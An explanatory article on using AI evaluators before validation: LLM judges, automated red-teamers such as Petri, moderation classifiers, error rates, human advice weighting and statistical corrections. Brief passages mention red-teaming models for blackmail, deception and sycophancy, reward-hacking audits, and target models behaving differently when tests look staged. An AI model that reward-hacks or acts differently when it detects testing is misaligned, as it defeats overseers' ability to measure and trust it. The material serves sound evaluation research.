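# Provisional outputs from AI evaluators that have not yet been validated

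## What an unvalidated evaluator is and what can be done with its outputs

An AI evaluator is a tool that scores, labels or attacks an AI system to measure it. Developers use evaluators to choose between two versions of a model, block harmful outputs or judge whether a model is safe to release. Many evaluators are AI systems themselves, and many are used before anyone knows how often they are wrong.

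An immature evaluator is one whose error rates for the purpose at hand are unknown or known to be high. A provisional output is a score, label or finding that such an evaluator produces before validation and that is marked as unvalidated. People disagree about whether teams should produce these outputs at all, because an early signal can point to a fault that nobody had time to look for but can also mislead people who rely on it too much.

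### Three kinds of evaluator

A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. OpenAI built one for its benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts in each occupation rank pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model made them, and the grader imitates those comparisons. OpenAI offers the grader to the public as "experimental" and still recommends human experts for the real measurement.

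An automated red-teamer is an AI system that searches for inputs that make another model fail. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a plain-language instruction, for instance to test whether a model will resort to blackmail. An "auditor" model then holds long conversations with the target model, simulating users and software tools, and a "judge" model scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and similar traits. The judge is a model grader, and either it or the auditor can introduce errors. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes another red-teamer, which uses reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in the company's web browser.

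A scoring classifier is a trained model that gives each text a label or score. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, together with a yes-or-no flag.

Teams use AI evaluators before validating them because expert grading is slow and expensive. In GDPval, an expert comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for nine comparisons per task for every model. Over 220 tasks, that is nearly 2,000 comparisons, or roughly a working year of expert time per model. Models also change faster than anyone can check the graders. The test results in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) date from September 2024 and cover no later datasets or models, yet the company's current guide shows developers how to attach the classifier to GPT-5.6. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argued in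 *Neither Valid nor Reliable* that language models had been adopted as judges faster than they had been scrutinized, and found low cost and easy scaling among the assumptions that drove their adoption.

### What validation establishes

Validating an evaluator means checking it against independent evidence for a stated purpose before relying on it for that purpose. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies publish the standard reference, *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*. Testing specialists apply the term "valid" to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, rather than to the test itself. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not show that the test can rate their teachers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency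 in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same rule to AI, saying that developers have to show validity "for the claim and use at issue" and that good predictive performance is not enough.

OpenAI's GDPval grader runs on GPT-5. It agreed less well with the experts when grading work from OpenAI's own more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own responses. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access and its inability to run any programming language but Python. The grader might be good enough to rank weak models on written work but still be a poor way to choose between two strong OpenAI models.

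People often run together three properties that validation has to keep apart: reliability, agreement with human labels, and construct validity.

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer twice. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical model from human testing to seven LLM judges. It measures how stable each judge is when the prompt changes separately from how closely the judge matches human ratings. Both measurements are needed because a grader that calls every text acceptable is perfectly stable but useless for telling good texts from bad ones.

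The usual evidence for a grader is its agreement with human labels, but an agreement rate doesn't mean much until it is compared with how often humans agree with each other and what a grader could score without judging anything. The GDPval grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one side sees a tie and the other a winner, so a grader that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The human raters may also have answered a different question from the one the grader received. Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) looked at three studies that tested graders on SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries. Only one gave the grader the definition of fluency that the human raters had used, and that study mixed in material about a speech disorder.

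A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it names. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this with judges deciding whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They edited either the wording alone or the claim itself, for example by deleting a hedge or widening the population, and human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach more. A valid judge should react to changes in the claim but not to changes in wording alone. Across seven judges, with cut-offs set so that verdicts stayed the same after at least 90% of the wording edits, the judges reacted to only about 32% of the edits to the claim. Chen and colleagues also found that simple models using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, so high agreement with labels like those is weak evidence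 that a judge assesses substance.

A red-teamer's scores may lack construct validity if the target model behaves differently when the situation looks staged. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how easily Petri transcripts can be told from real use. On its "realism win rate", where higher means harder to distinguish, audits for reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its point) averaged 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases raised the figure to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is some reassurance about the reward-hacking score but not about other scores.

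### Error rates and the base rate

For a tool that flags violations, sensitivity is the share of violations it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are violations, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are violations, and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

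| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 135 outputs and is right about 40 of them, so its precision is about 30%. In general, with base rate b:

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The share of the grader's flags that are correct is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were violations, that share would fall to about 7%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) likewise argues that even a good tool for predicting violent crime raises mostly false alarms when such crime is rare.

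Other summaries of this grader are also misleading. Its verdicts are correct for 895 of the 1,000 outputs, fewer than the 950 that a grader would get right by never flagging anything. Its raw flagged rate of 13.5% is nearly three times the true rate of 5%, an error that analysts can correct with some human labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. The flags are still useful, because a person who reads the 135 flagged outputs finds 40 violations, while 135 picked at random would contain about seven.

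All of this assumes that someone knows the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, but neither is a fixed property of the tool. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports on a judge used to detect violations, such as breaches of confidentiality, by AI agents with a memory. The judge caught nearly every violation in all three datasets, but its precision was 0.90 on data from Enron and 0.47 on synthetic data about a registrar's office. The counts imply a specificity of about 0.99 on the Enron data and 0.71 on the registrar data. The second figure is lower because the judge flagged ordinary professional routines as violations. A team that had checked the judge only on the Enron data would have greatly overestimated the share of its flags on the registrar data that were correct.

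### How provisional outputs mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation did not flag. In an error of commission, a reviewer confirms one of the 95 wrong flags in the example above, although the text is harmless. In an error of omission, the reviewer passes one of the 10 missed violations because the evaluator did not flag it.

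Anchoring happens when a number or label that someone sees first influences their later judgment. A reviewer who sees a harm score of 0.8 may rate a text as more harmful than they would have without the score, even if they then read the whole text carefully.

Silent promotion is the use of a provisional output for a purpose that needs validation, without anyone deciding or recording that the evaluator passed. For example, a team might introduce a score to sort transcripts for reading, and six months later someone might cite it in the case for releasing a model. A similar practice is common in research. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using LLM judges, that researchers often assume earlier studies validated a judge and use it on new tasks without checking it again.

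### Options between a ban and full trust

A team with an immature evaluator has at least six choices.

1. Do not run it. The tool misleads nobody and informs nobody, and the team collects no outputs to check it against.
2. Run it hidden. In a hidden run the team stores the outputs while the people making decisions do not see them. Comparing the two later gives an estimate of the error rates without touching any decision. The price is that a correct alarm goes unheard in the meantime.
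3. Show the output only after an independent judgment. The reviewer first records an independent label, meaning a judgment made without sight of the evaluator's output, and then sees the score and may reconsider. This saves no human labor on the items it covers.
4. Show it at once with a label such as "experimental" or "not validated".
5. Let it trigger a human check. The flag determines which items people read, and people determine the verdict. Whatever the evaluator misses goes unread, unless the team also samples from the unflagged items.
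6. Let it decide. The output blocks a text, ranks two models or passes a release test with nobody in between.

The order runs only roughly from least influence to most, since a flag that sends a transcript to a reader who never sees the score may influence that reader less than a labeled number on a dashboard would.

The same output can be used in several of these ways at once. OpenAI's moderation guide suggests using the scores for logs, human-review queues and content filtering. It warns developers not to treat them as "an automatic blocking decision", though a developer can still set up a system that blocks content based on the score alone. The guide also notes that thresholds may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the underlying model.

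### Three positions

One position is to allow free use of early outputs, with a label at most. This is defensible if people discount a weak signal by about the right amount. Anthropic's case for Petri comes near this position, though the company also advises reading the transcripts carefully alongside the numbers. It called Petri's first results, from 111 test scenarios on 14 models, "both very provisional and extremely valuable". It argued that progress is hard on concerns nobody can measure, and that even coarse scores help researchers decide where to look. It added that a transcript in which a model does something alarming is informative however reliable the average scores are. That last argument is good, but it covers only positive findings, because a low score from an unvalidated red-teamer may mean a safe model or a poor search. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of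 every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 on, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that development passed to an independent nonprofit in May 2026.

The opposite position is to forbid outputs until the evaluator has been validated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* supplies much of the reasoning for this position, although it calls for better practice, not a ban. If readers cannot discount a number once they have seen it, withholding it is the only protection. The tool must still be run, because validation needs outputs to check. In practice, this means a hidden run or a separate test set. The drawback is that some faults may go unnoticed during validation.

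A middle position is that a team may use early outputs only for stated uses. It rests on what philosophers of science call adequacy for purpose, the view that one should judge a tool by how well it serves a given user and aim in given circumstances. Chehbouni and colleagues base *LLJ Cards* on this view. Its 45 questions cover, among other things, who will read the results, what harm a wrong result could do and when someone will evaluate the judge again. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that moderate agreement with human labels can be enough for some uses. A team could then use a grader with 30% precision to choose which transcripts people read, but not to fail a model. This position depends on the limits holding after the outputs have begun to circulate, and silent promotion would break them.

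## When a weak score helps or harms the person who sees it, in theory

The case for letting people see an early score starts from a theorem. If someone reasons perfectly and a piece of information takes no money, time or effort to get, looking at it before deciding can never lower the result they should expect. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

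### The argument from free information

Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that a new version of its model has a serious fault. An audit would cost 10 units and would certainly find the fault, while an unnoticed fault would cost 100. Without more information, the team should skip the audit, because the expected loss from skipping it is 5, which is less than the audit's cost of 10.

Suppose the team now has an evaluator with the same sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 as the grader in the earlier example. A flagged version again has about a 30% chance of being faulty, so the team should audit it. An unflagged version has about a 1% chance, so the team can skip the audit. The evaluator cuts the expected cost per version by more than half, from 5 to 2.35, even though most of its flags are wrong. Of that 2.35, 1.35 is for audits and 1 comes from faults the evaluator misses.

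Good's proof covers every decision of this kind. A person who is about to see a result can always plan to ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. That plan is worth exactly as much as deciding now. Picking the best action after each possible result can only match the plan or beat it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, writes the conclusion as an inequality, which in words is:

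sum over possible results of (probability of the result × best expected utility given that result) ≥ best expected utility without looking

Expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The left side is strictly larger unless one action is best whatever the result.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information, or "experiment," more informative than another if people can reach any level of risk with the first that they can reach with the second, whatever they stand to lose. Kosenko (2021) gives the modern version, that every person who maximizes expected utility prefers experiment A to experiment B exactly when B is a "garbling" of A, meaning that adding noise to A's results could produce B's. A reviewer's reading of a transcript is a garbling of the reading and a grader's score taken together, since the reviewer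 can ignore the score. An ideal reviewer therefore does at least as well with the score as without it, however poor the grader. Even a grader that is wrong more often than right is useful to someone who knows this and reverses its verdicts.

### What the argument assumes

The ideal reviewer knows the score's error rates, gives the score the right weight and loses nothing by seeing it. All three assumptions are doubtful when the evaluator has not yet been validated.

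If nobody knows the error rates, a strict Bayesian would say that the reviewer can still act on a best guess about them, and Good's theorem then holds. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to people who update on evidence they are unsure of. But some philosophers think that a person with very little evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to such a person under the existing plausible decision theories for people who hold such ranges.

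The assumption about weight is more demanding than it looks because, as Neth points out, Good's proof requires people to be certain before they look that they will update correctly afterwards. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and she can see the first toss for free. If she reacts correctly to it, she makes a modest bet worth a third of a dollar on average. If she overreacts, she makes a reckless bet that loses two dollars on average. Declining to bet is worth nothing, so she should refuse to look if she thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven. Neth offers blind grading as a real case of this, because a teacher who knows that a student got an A last time might give that fact too much weight.

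Neth notes that, as Good himself showed in 1974, the argument fails when one person decides whether somebody else should see the information. A safety lead who chooses what reviewers see is in this position. Reviewers whose beliefs or aims differ from the lead's could respond sensibly to a score by their own standards and still make choices that the lead considers worse.

Wheeler describes the common Bayesian view that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of learning. Seeing an unvalidated score has at least one such cost, because the reviewer can no longer supply an independent label for that item, and the team needs independent labels to validate the evaluator.

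### How wrong the weight can be

How much harm a wrong weight does is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer rates the harmfulness of a text from 0 to 100, then sees a grader's score and moves a fraction w of the way toward it. The reviewer is right on average, with an error variance (average squared error) of V. The score has an average squared error of M, which includes any bias. If the two errors are independent, the blended rating has an average squared error of

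(1 − w)²V + w²M

The blend's error is (1 − w) times the reviewer's error plus w times the grader's. Squaring that sum also produces a term with both errors multiplied together, but this term averages out to zero. The score does harm when the blend's error exceeds V, which happens when

M > V(2 − w)/w

The ideal weight is V/(V + M), which leaves an average squared error of VM/(V + M), smaller than either the reviewer's or the grader's alone. In the table, "typical error" is the square root of the average squared error, and the reviewer's is 10 points.

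| Weight on the score | Score harms if M exceeds | Grader's typical error at that limit | Grader's typical error for which the weight is ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7V | 24 points | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 3V | 17 points | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 1.5V | 12 points | 5 points |

These limits are wide enough that a cautious reviewer gains something even from a grader whose errors are twice as large as their own. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) uses the same model for advice between people, and also allows for the person misjudging how accurate the adviser is. The paper's formula implies that someone who sets the weight by their own estimate of M/V loses on average only if that estimate is less than half the true ratio. If the estimate is a quarter of the true ratio, the person loses only when M is more than twice V. So a reviewer needs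 only a rough idea of how bad the grader is, at least for single items and independent errors.

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice. In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise their own. The weight is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the participant's first estimate and the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. *Receiving other people's advice* also reports that people favor their own opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discount advice more. At a weight of 0.39, advice does harm only if M exceeds about 4.1V. This evidence suggests that people typically give advice too little weight, which reduces accuracy when the adviser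 is good but limits the harm when the adviser is bad.

Bailey and colleagues found that people with no useful information about an adviser gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with an objective answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. Many ratings of AI outputs are subjective or uncertain. At a weight of 0.55, seeing a score makes a reviewer more accurate only if the grader's average squared error is less than about 2.6 times the reviewer's. Descriptions that suggested a poor adviser lowered the weight only to 0.32, compared with 0.37 for a neutral description. The best weight for a grader with three times the reviewer's typical error is 0.1. A reviewer who gives it 0.32 ends up with an average squared error 38% larger than if they had never seen the score.

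The same average weight can also result from very different habits. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people tend either to average two estimates or to choose one of them outright, and found averaging more effective. Bednarik and Schultze report that participants in Soll and Larrick's experiments chose in nearly half of all cases and averaged in about a fifth. Suppose a reviewer adopts a weak score completely 39% of the time and ignores it otherwise, with no skill at telling which estimate is better. The average weight is still 0.39, but the score does harm as soon as M exceeds V, whereas the limit is 4.1V for a reviewer who gives the score a weight of 0.39 every time.

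Whether people do compromise between their own estimate and a machine's may depend on feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 participants estimated the mix of colors in a display, saw a machine's recommendation, revised their estimates and then learned the answer. Most participants gave the recommendation a steady weight. While the machine was very accurate, that weight was 0.57, although the ideal was above 0.9. When the researchers made the machine less accurate, the weight fell to 0.32. The recommendations were then off by 5.00 percentage points on average, the participants' first estimates by 2.91 and their final estimates by 2.75. The bad advice therefore helped, but less than it could have, since the blending formula predicts an error of about 2.5 if one treats these averages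 as typical errors.

On the first degraded trial, before any feedback, participants still gave the machine a weight of about 0.5. With errors of that size, an equal blend gains almost nothing. People who use an unvalidated evaluator often go months without being told the right answer after each item.

Publishing the error rates would only partly help. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants judged the direction of moving dots with seven artificial advisers of differing skill. They adapted to each adviser and usually gained from the advice, but they fell well short of the best possible use of it, even in an experiment where the researchers told them their own accuracy and the adviser's. The shortfall was largest with the better advisers. Advice can also cause harm that doesn't show in a person's best guess.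 *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) examines how advice can make people more overconfident even though their estimates would improve if they used more of it.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports that research on automated aids generally finds that a person and a machine together perform somewhere between the person alone and the machine alone. This is a further reason to be cautious about the formula, which allows the pair to beat both. Under the reported pattern, a machine that is better than the person improves the person's performance. If the pattern also holds for graders that are worse than their reviewers, showing the score would make those reviewers less accurate.

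### Better ratings, worse averages

Evaluators are often used to measure a whole AI model rather than to judge one text, and blending their scores with a person's own ratings can make every rating more accurate but the average less accurate. Bednarik and Schultze leave bias out of their model for simplicity, but in this case bias determines whether blending helps or harms.

Suppose the reviewer and the grader each have a random error of 10 points, but the grader also scores everything 5 points too high. V is then 100 and M is 125. With a weight of 0.5, the expected squared error of each rating falls from 100 to about 56, so the typical error drops from 10 points to 7.5.

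Now the team averages 1,000 ratings. Random errors mostly cancel, so the reviewer's unaided average would typically be off by about 0.3 points. The grader's bias does not cancel, because half of it is in every blended rating. The blended average is therefore 2.5 points too high, about eight times the typical error of the unaided one. The blended average is worse than the unaided one whenever there are more than eight items. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) note more generally that an average of judgments should converge on the truth if the bias is small or zero.

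The ideal weight to give this grader's score is 44% when rating one text, but about 0.4% when estimating the mean of 1,000 texts. A reviewer who rates each text as well as possible will therefore produce a badly biased average, even though no mistake is visible in any individual rating.

If the grader adds the same 5 points to every model's outputs, the bias cancels when the team subtracts one model's average from another's. It does not cancel if the grader favors one of the models, which is a real risk when the grader is from the same model family. Reviewers have biases too, and a grader biased in the opposite direction could bring the average closer to the truth, though a team could hardly count on that. With some labels from reviewers who have not seen the score, the team can estimate the grader's bias and correct for it statistically. Labels from reviewers who had already given the score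 a weight of 0.5 would reveal only half of the bias.

### When the reviewer and the grader make the same mistakes

The thresholds so far assume that the two errors are independent. But a reviewer and a model grader might both give too much credit to a confident tone, or both miss the same technical flaw. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the blend's average squared error gains an extra term:

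2w(1 − w)ρ√(VM)

If the grader's and reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, the largest grader error variance at which the score still helps falls from 5.7V to about 2.2V at a weight of 0.3, from 3V to about 1.7V at 0.5, and from 1.5V to about 1.2V at 0.8. Here V is the reviewer's error variance, and the weight is how much the reviewer relies on the score. For a grader whose typical error is twice the reviewer's, the best weight is 0.2 if the errors are independent and zero if their correlation is 0.5.

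*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of an AI's advice as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge minus a penalty for using it badly. The mistake it studies is correlation neglect, which means treating advice as independent when it rests partly on evidence the person already has. For example, a doctor might count a test result once in their own diagnosis and again in the AI's recommendation. When the overlap is small, the advice helps even people who make this mistake. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes them less accurate, and it is better to withhold the advice until the AI improves. When the overlap is large, advising them is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

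Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add distrust to the same model. Their accuracy formula implies that an AI can harm a person who ignores the overlap only if the person already has more than 1 − β/2 of the AI's evidence, where β is the person's trust in the AI and 1 means full trust. At full trust, harm becomes possible once more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. If three quarters of it overlaps, the AI does harm unless its evidence is at least half as informative as the person's own. In data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, Kong and colleagues estimated β at 0.285. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before the advice could hurt. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people helped by GPT-4o,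 the stronger model, did worse than GPT-4o alone.

Distrust does not always offset double-counting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarizes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also ignored how those predictions depended on information the radiologists already had. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance.

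### The cost of acting blind

Hiding a score until validation ends avoids all of these harms, but the team then makes its decisions without the score. If the team in the earlier example, with a 5% chance of a fault in each version, ships 12 versions before validation is complete, its expected loss without the evaluator's flags is 60. Acting on the flags would reduce that to about 28 if the evaluator is as good as the team hopes, so hiding them would increase the expected loss by about 32.

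Suppose the evaluator is worse and leaves only 50% of sound versions unflagged instead of 90%, but the team still audits after every flag. The expected cost is then about 74, which is 14 more than with no flags. Under these numbers, showing the flags lowers the expected cost if the team thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the evaluator is the 90% one. An ideal team that thought the chance was lower would look at the flags and ignore them, as Good's theorem requires. Auditing after every flag breaks even when the specificity, the share of sound versions left unflagged, is about 62%. The judge for AI agents with a memory had a specificity of about 99% on one data set and 71% on another, so it would have been above break-even on both if it caught 80% of faults.

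The result changes if a clean score can lead the team to skip a check it would otherwise do. Suppose the chance of a fault is 20%, and without an evaluator the team audits every version at a cost of 10 each. Skipping the audit when the evaluator raises no flag lowers the expected cost to 6.4 if the evaluator catches 80% of faults, but raises it to 13.6 if it catches only 40%. The break-even sensitivity is 60%.

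The team also discovers this second kind of error much more slowly. Every needless audit shows that a flag was wrong, so a team that has overestimated the evaluator's specificity will find out within a few versions. But when the team skips an audit because there was no flag, it doesn't learn about a fault the evaluator missed until that fault causes damage.

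## Estimating failure rates with an unvalidated grader and a few human labels

A team that hides a grader's scores from its decision-makers can still use them to estimate how often a model fails, but only if people also label a random sample of outputs without seeing the scores. The estimate can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts the grader, because the labels show how far off the grader is on average.

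### Correcting the flagged rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a simple correction in 1978, for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A grader flags some of the violations and wrongly flags some of the acceptable outputs, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

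true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, flagged 13.5% of 1,000 outputs. The correction gives 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%, which is the true rate.

The result depends heavily on the error rates the team uses. If the team wrongly believes the specificity is 0.95, it gets 0.085 / 0.75, or 11.3%. If it knows only that the specificity is between 0.865 and 1, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 17%. Running the grader on more outputs does not help, because it only makes the 13.5% more precise.

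Modeling the grader's biases without labels doesn't solve the problem either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that compare answers in pairs and tend to prefer elaborate ones. A statistical model with one term for each answer's quality and another for the judge's bias toward elaborate answers can't separate the two from verdicts alone. Lowering the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and raising the bias by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every split between quality and bias fit the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

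The fitted model's estimate of bias therefore depends on the assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated. Where Xu and colleagues made this true by design, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. On two existing datasets, the correction made results worse. Ten or more trusted labels were enough to test whether to apply it. The test never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 decisions, though the sample can only rule out an error rate above 6%.

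### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that needs labels but no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Count a violation or a flag as 1 and anything else as 0. The team then takes three steps:

1. Average the grader's labels over all the outputs that people have not labeled.
2. For each output that people have labeled, subtract the grader's label from the human one, and average these differences.
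3. Add the two averages.

Suppose the grader flags 1,350 of 10,000 outputs, or 13.5%, and people label another 200 outputs picked at random from the same source. If the true violation rate is 5%, a typical sample would contain 10 violations and 27 flags. The human rate minus the grader's rate is then (10 − 27) / 200, or −8.5 percentage points. Adding this difference to 13.5% gives the corrected estimate of 5%.

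The method also works for scores on a scale. Its confidence intervals are valid in large samples, whatever system supplies the predictions, if the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same distribution. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared it with an earlier way of correcting for prediction errors and found that it controlled error rates, which the earlier method generally did not.

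A valid interval can still be a wide one. With n labeled and N unlabeled outputs, the squared standard error is

variance of (human − grader) / n + variance of grader / N

In the example, the variance of the estimate is 0.0978 / 200 + 0.1168 / 10,000, so the standard error is 2.2 points. Each human label has a variance of 0.0475, so the 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.5 points. The team would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader. Violations are rare, so nearly all the human labels are zeros and their average is fairly stable. The grader disagrees with the human label on 10.5% of outputs, and subtracting its labels adds more noise than it removes.

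Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (grader's average over the unlabeled outputs − grader's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best λ is the covariance of the human and grader labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the grader's labels. Here that is 0.03325 / (1.02 × 0.1168), or about 0.28.

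This version uses the grader to check whether the sample is unusual. Suppose the sample of 200 outputs contains 12 violations, and the grader flags 33 outputs. The labels alone give an estimated violation rate of 6%. The grader flagged 16.5% of the sample but only 13.5% of the other outputs, which suggests that violations are overrepresented in the sample. The plain method subtracts the whole 3-point gap and gets 3%, which is too low. The tuned method subtracts only 28% of the gap and gets 5.2%.

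The table compares the methods when the true failure rate is 5%. The last column gives the number of human labels needed to match each method's precision without a grader.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | 0.3 points, but 8.5 points too high | none |
| 200 labels alone | 1.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates estimated from the 200 labels | 3.1 points | about 50 |
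| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points | about 95 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.4 points | about 250 |

The raw rate is the most misleading estimate because its conventional 95% interval, about 12.8% to 14.2%, makes it look the most precise. Rogan-Gladen does badly because it divides by 0.7, which magnifies every sampling error, and because it estimates specificity from a small sample. The figure for the tuned method is slightly optimistic because in practice the team has to estimate λ from the same 200 labels.

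None of these methods makes the grader's individual verdicts more accurate. An estimate of 5% means that about 500 of the 10,000 outputs are violations, but it doesn't show which ones, and 70% of the grader's flags are still wrong.

### How many labels a grader can save

In this example, using the grader is equivalent to adding about 50 labels to the existing 200, a modest gain of 25%. But running a grader usually costs much less than getting 50 expert judgments.

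How much the grader helps depends on the model being evaluated as well as on the grader. If half of the outputs were violations, using a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would be equivalent to almost doubling the number of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the possible reduction in human labels depends on the correlation between the grader's labels and the true ones. They also proved that if the grader is less accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at its own task, no method of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the example, because the grader classifies 89.5% of the outputs correctly and the model behaves acceptably in 95% of them. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw larger reductions only when leading models graded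 much weaker ones.

The newest models are difficult to test with only a few human labels because they are the most likely to outperform the grader. A grader's agreement rate is also a poor guide to its value, since a grader that agrees with people on 90% of outputs can still overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 10 points.

Simulations support the ranking in the table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of sets of 2,000 outputs with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. The tuned method typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the plain one. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. Chen and colleagues also proved that for yes-or-no labels, no standard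 estimator outperforms the tuned method in large samples.

In their test on real data, the AI judges seem to have added almost nothing to the human labels. The test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison, served as human labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the 90% interval around the judge's raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width, but the textbook formula for 41 to 49 votes alone gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26. In half of the cases, the judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.14, where guessing would give 1.

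*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Its simulations used sets of 1,000 answers with 200 labels, and a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracies, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

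The same work suggests that about 200 labels can bring the width of the interval below 0.1, but this is not a general rule. The figure is for a case in which the corrected accuracy is exactly zero, so the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. By the paper's own variance formula, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would need about 640 labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. To reduce the number of labels needed, the paper suggests labeling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

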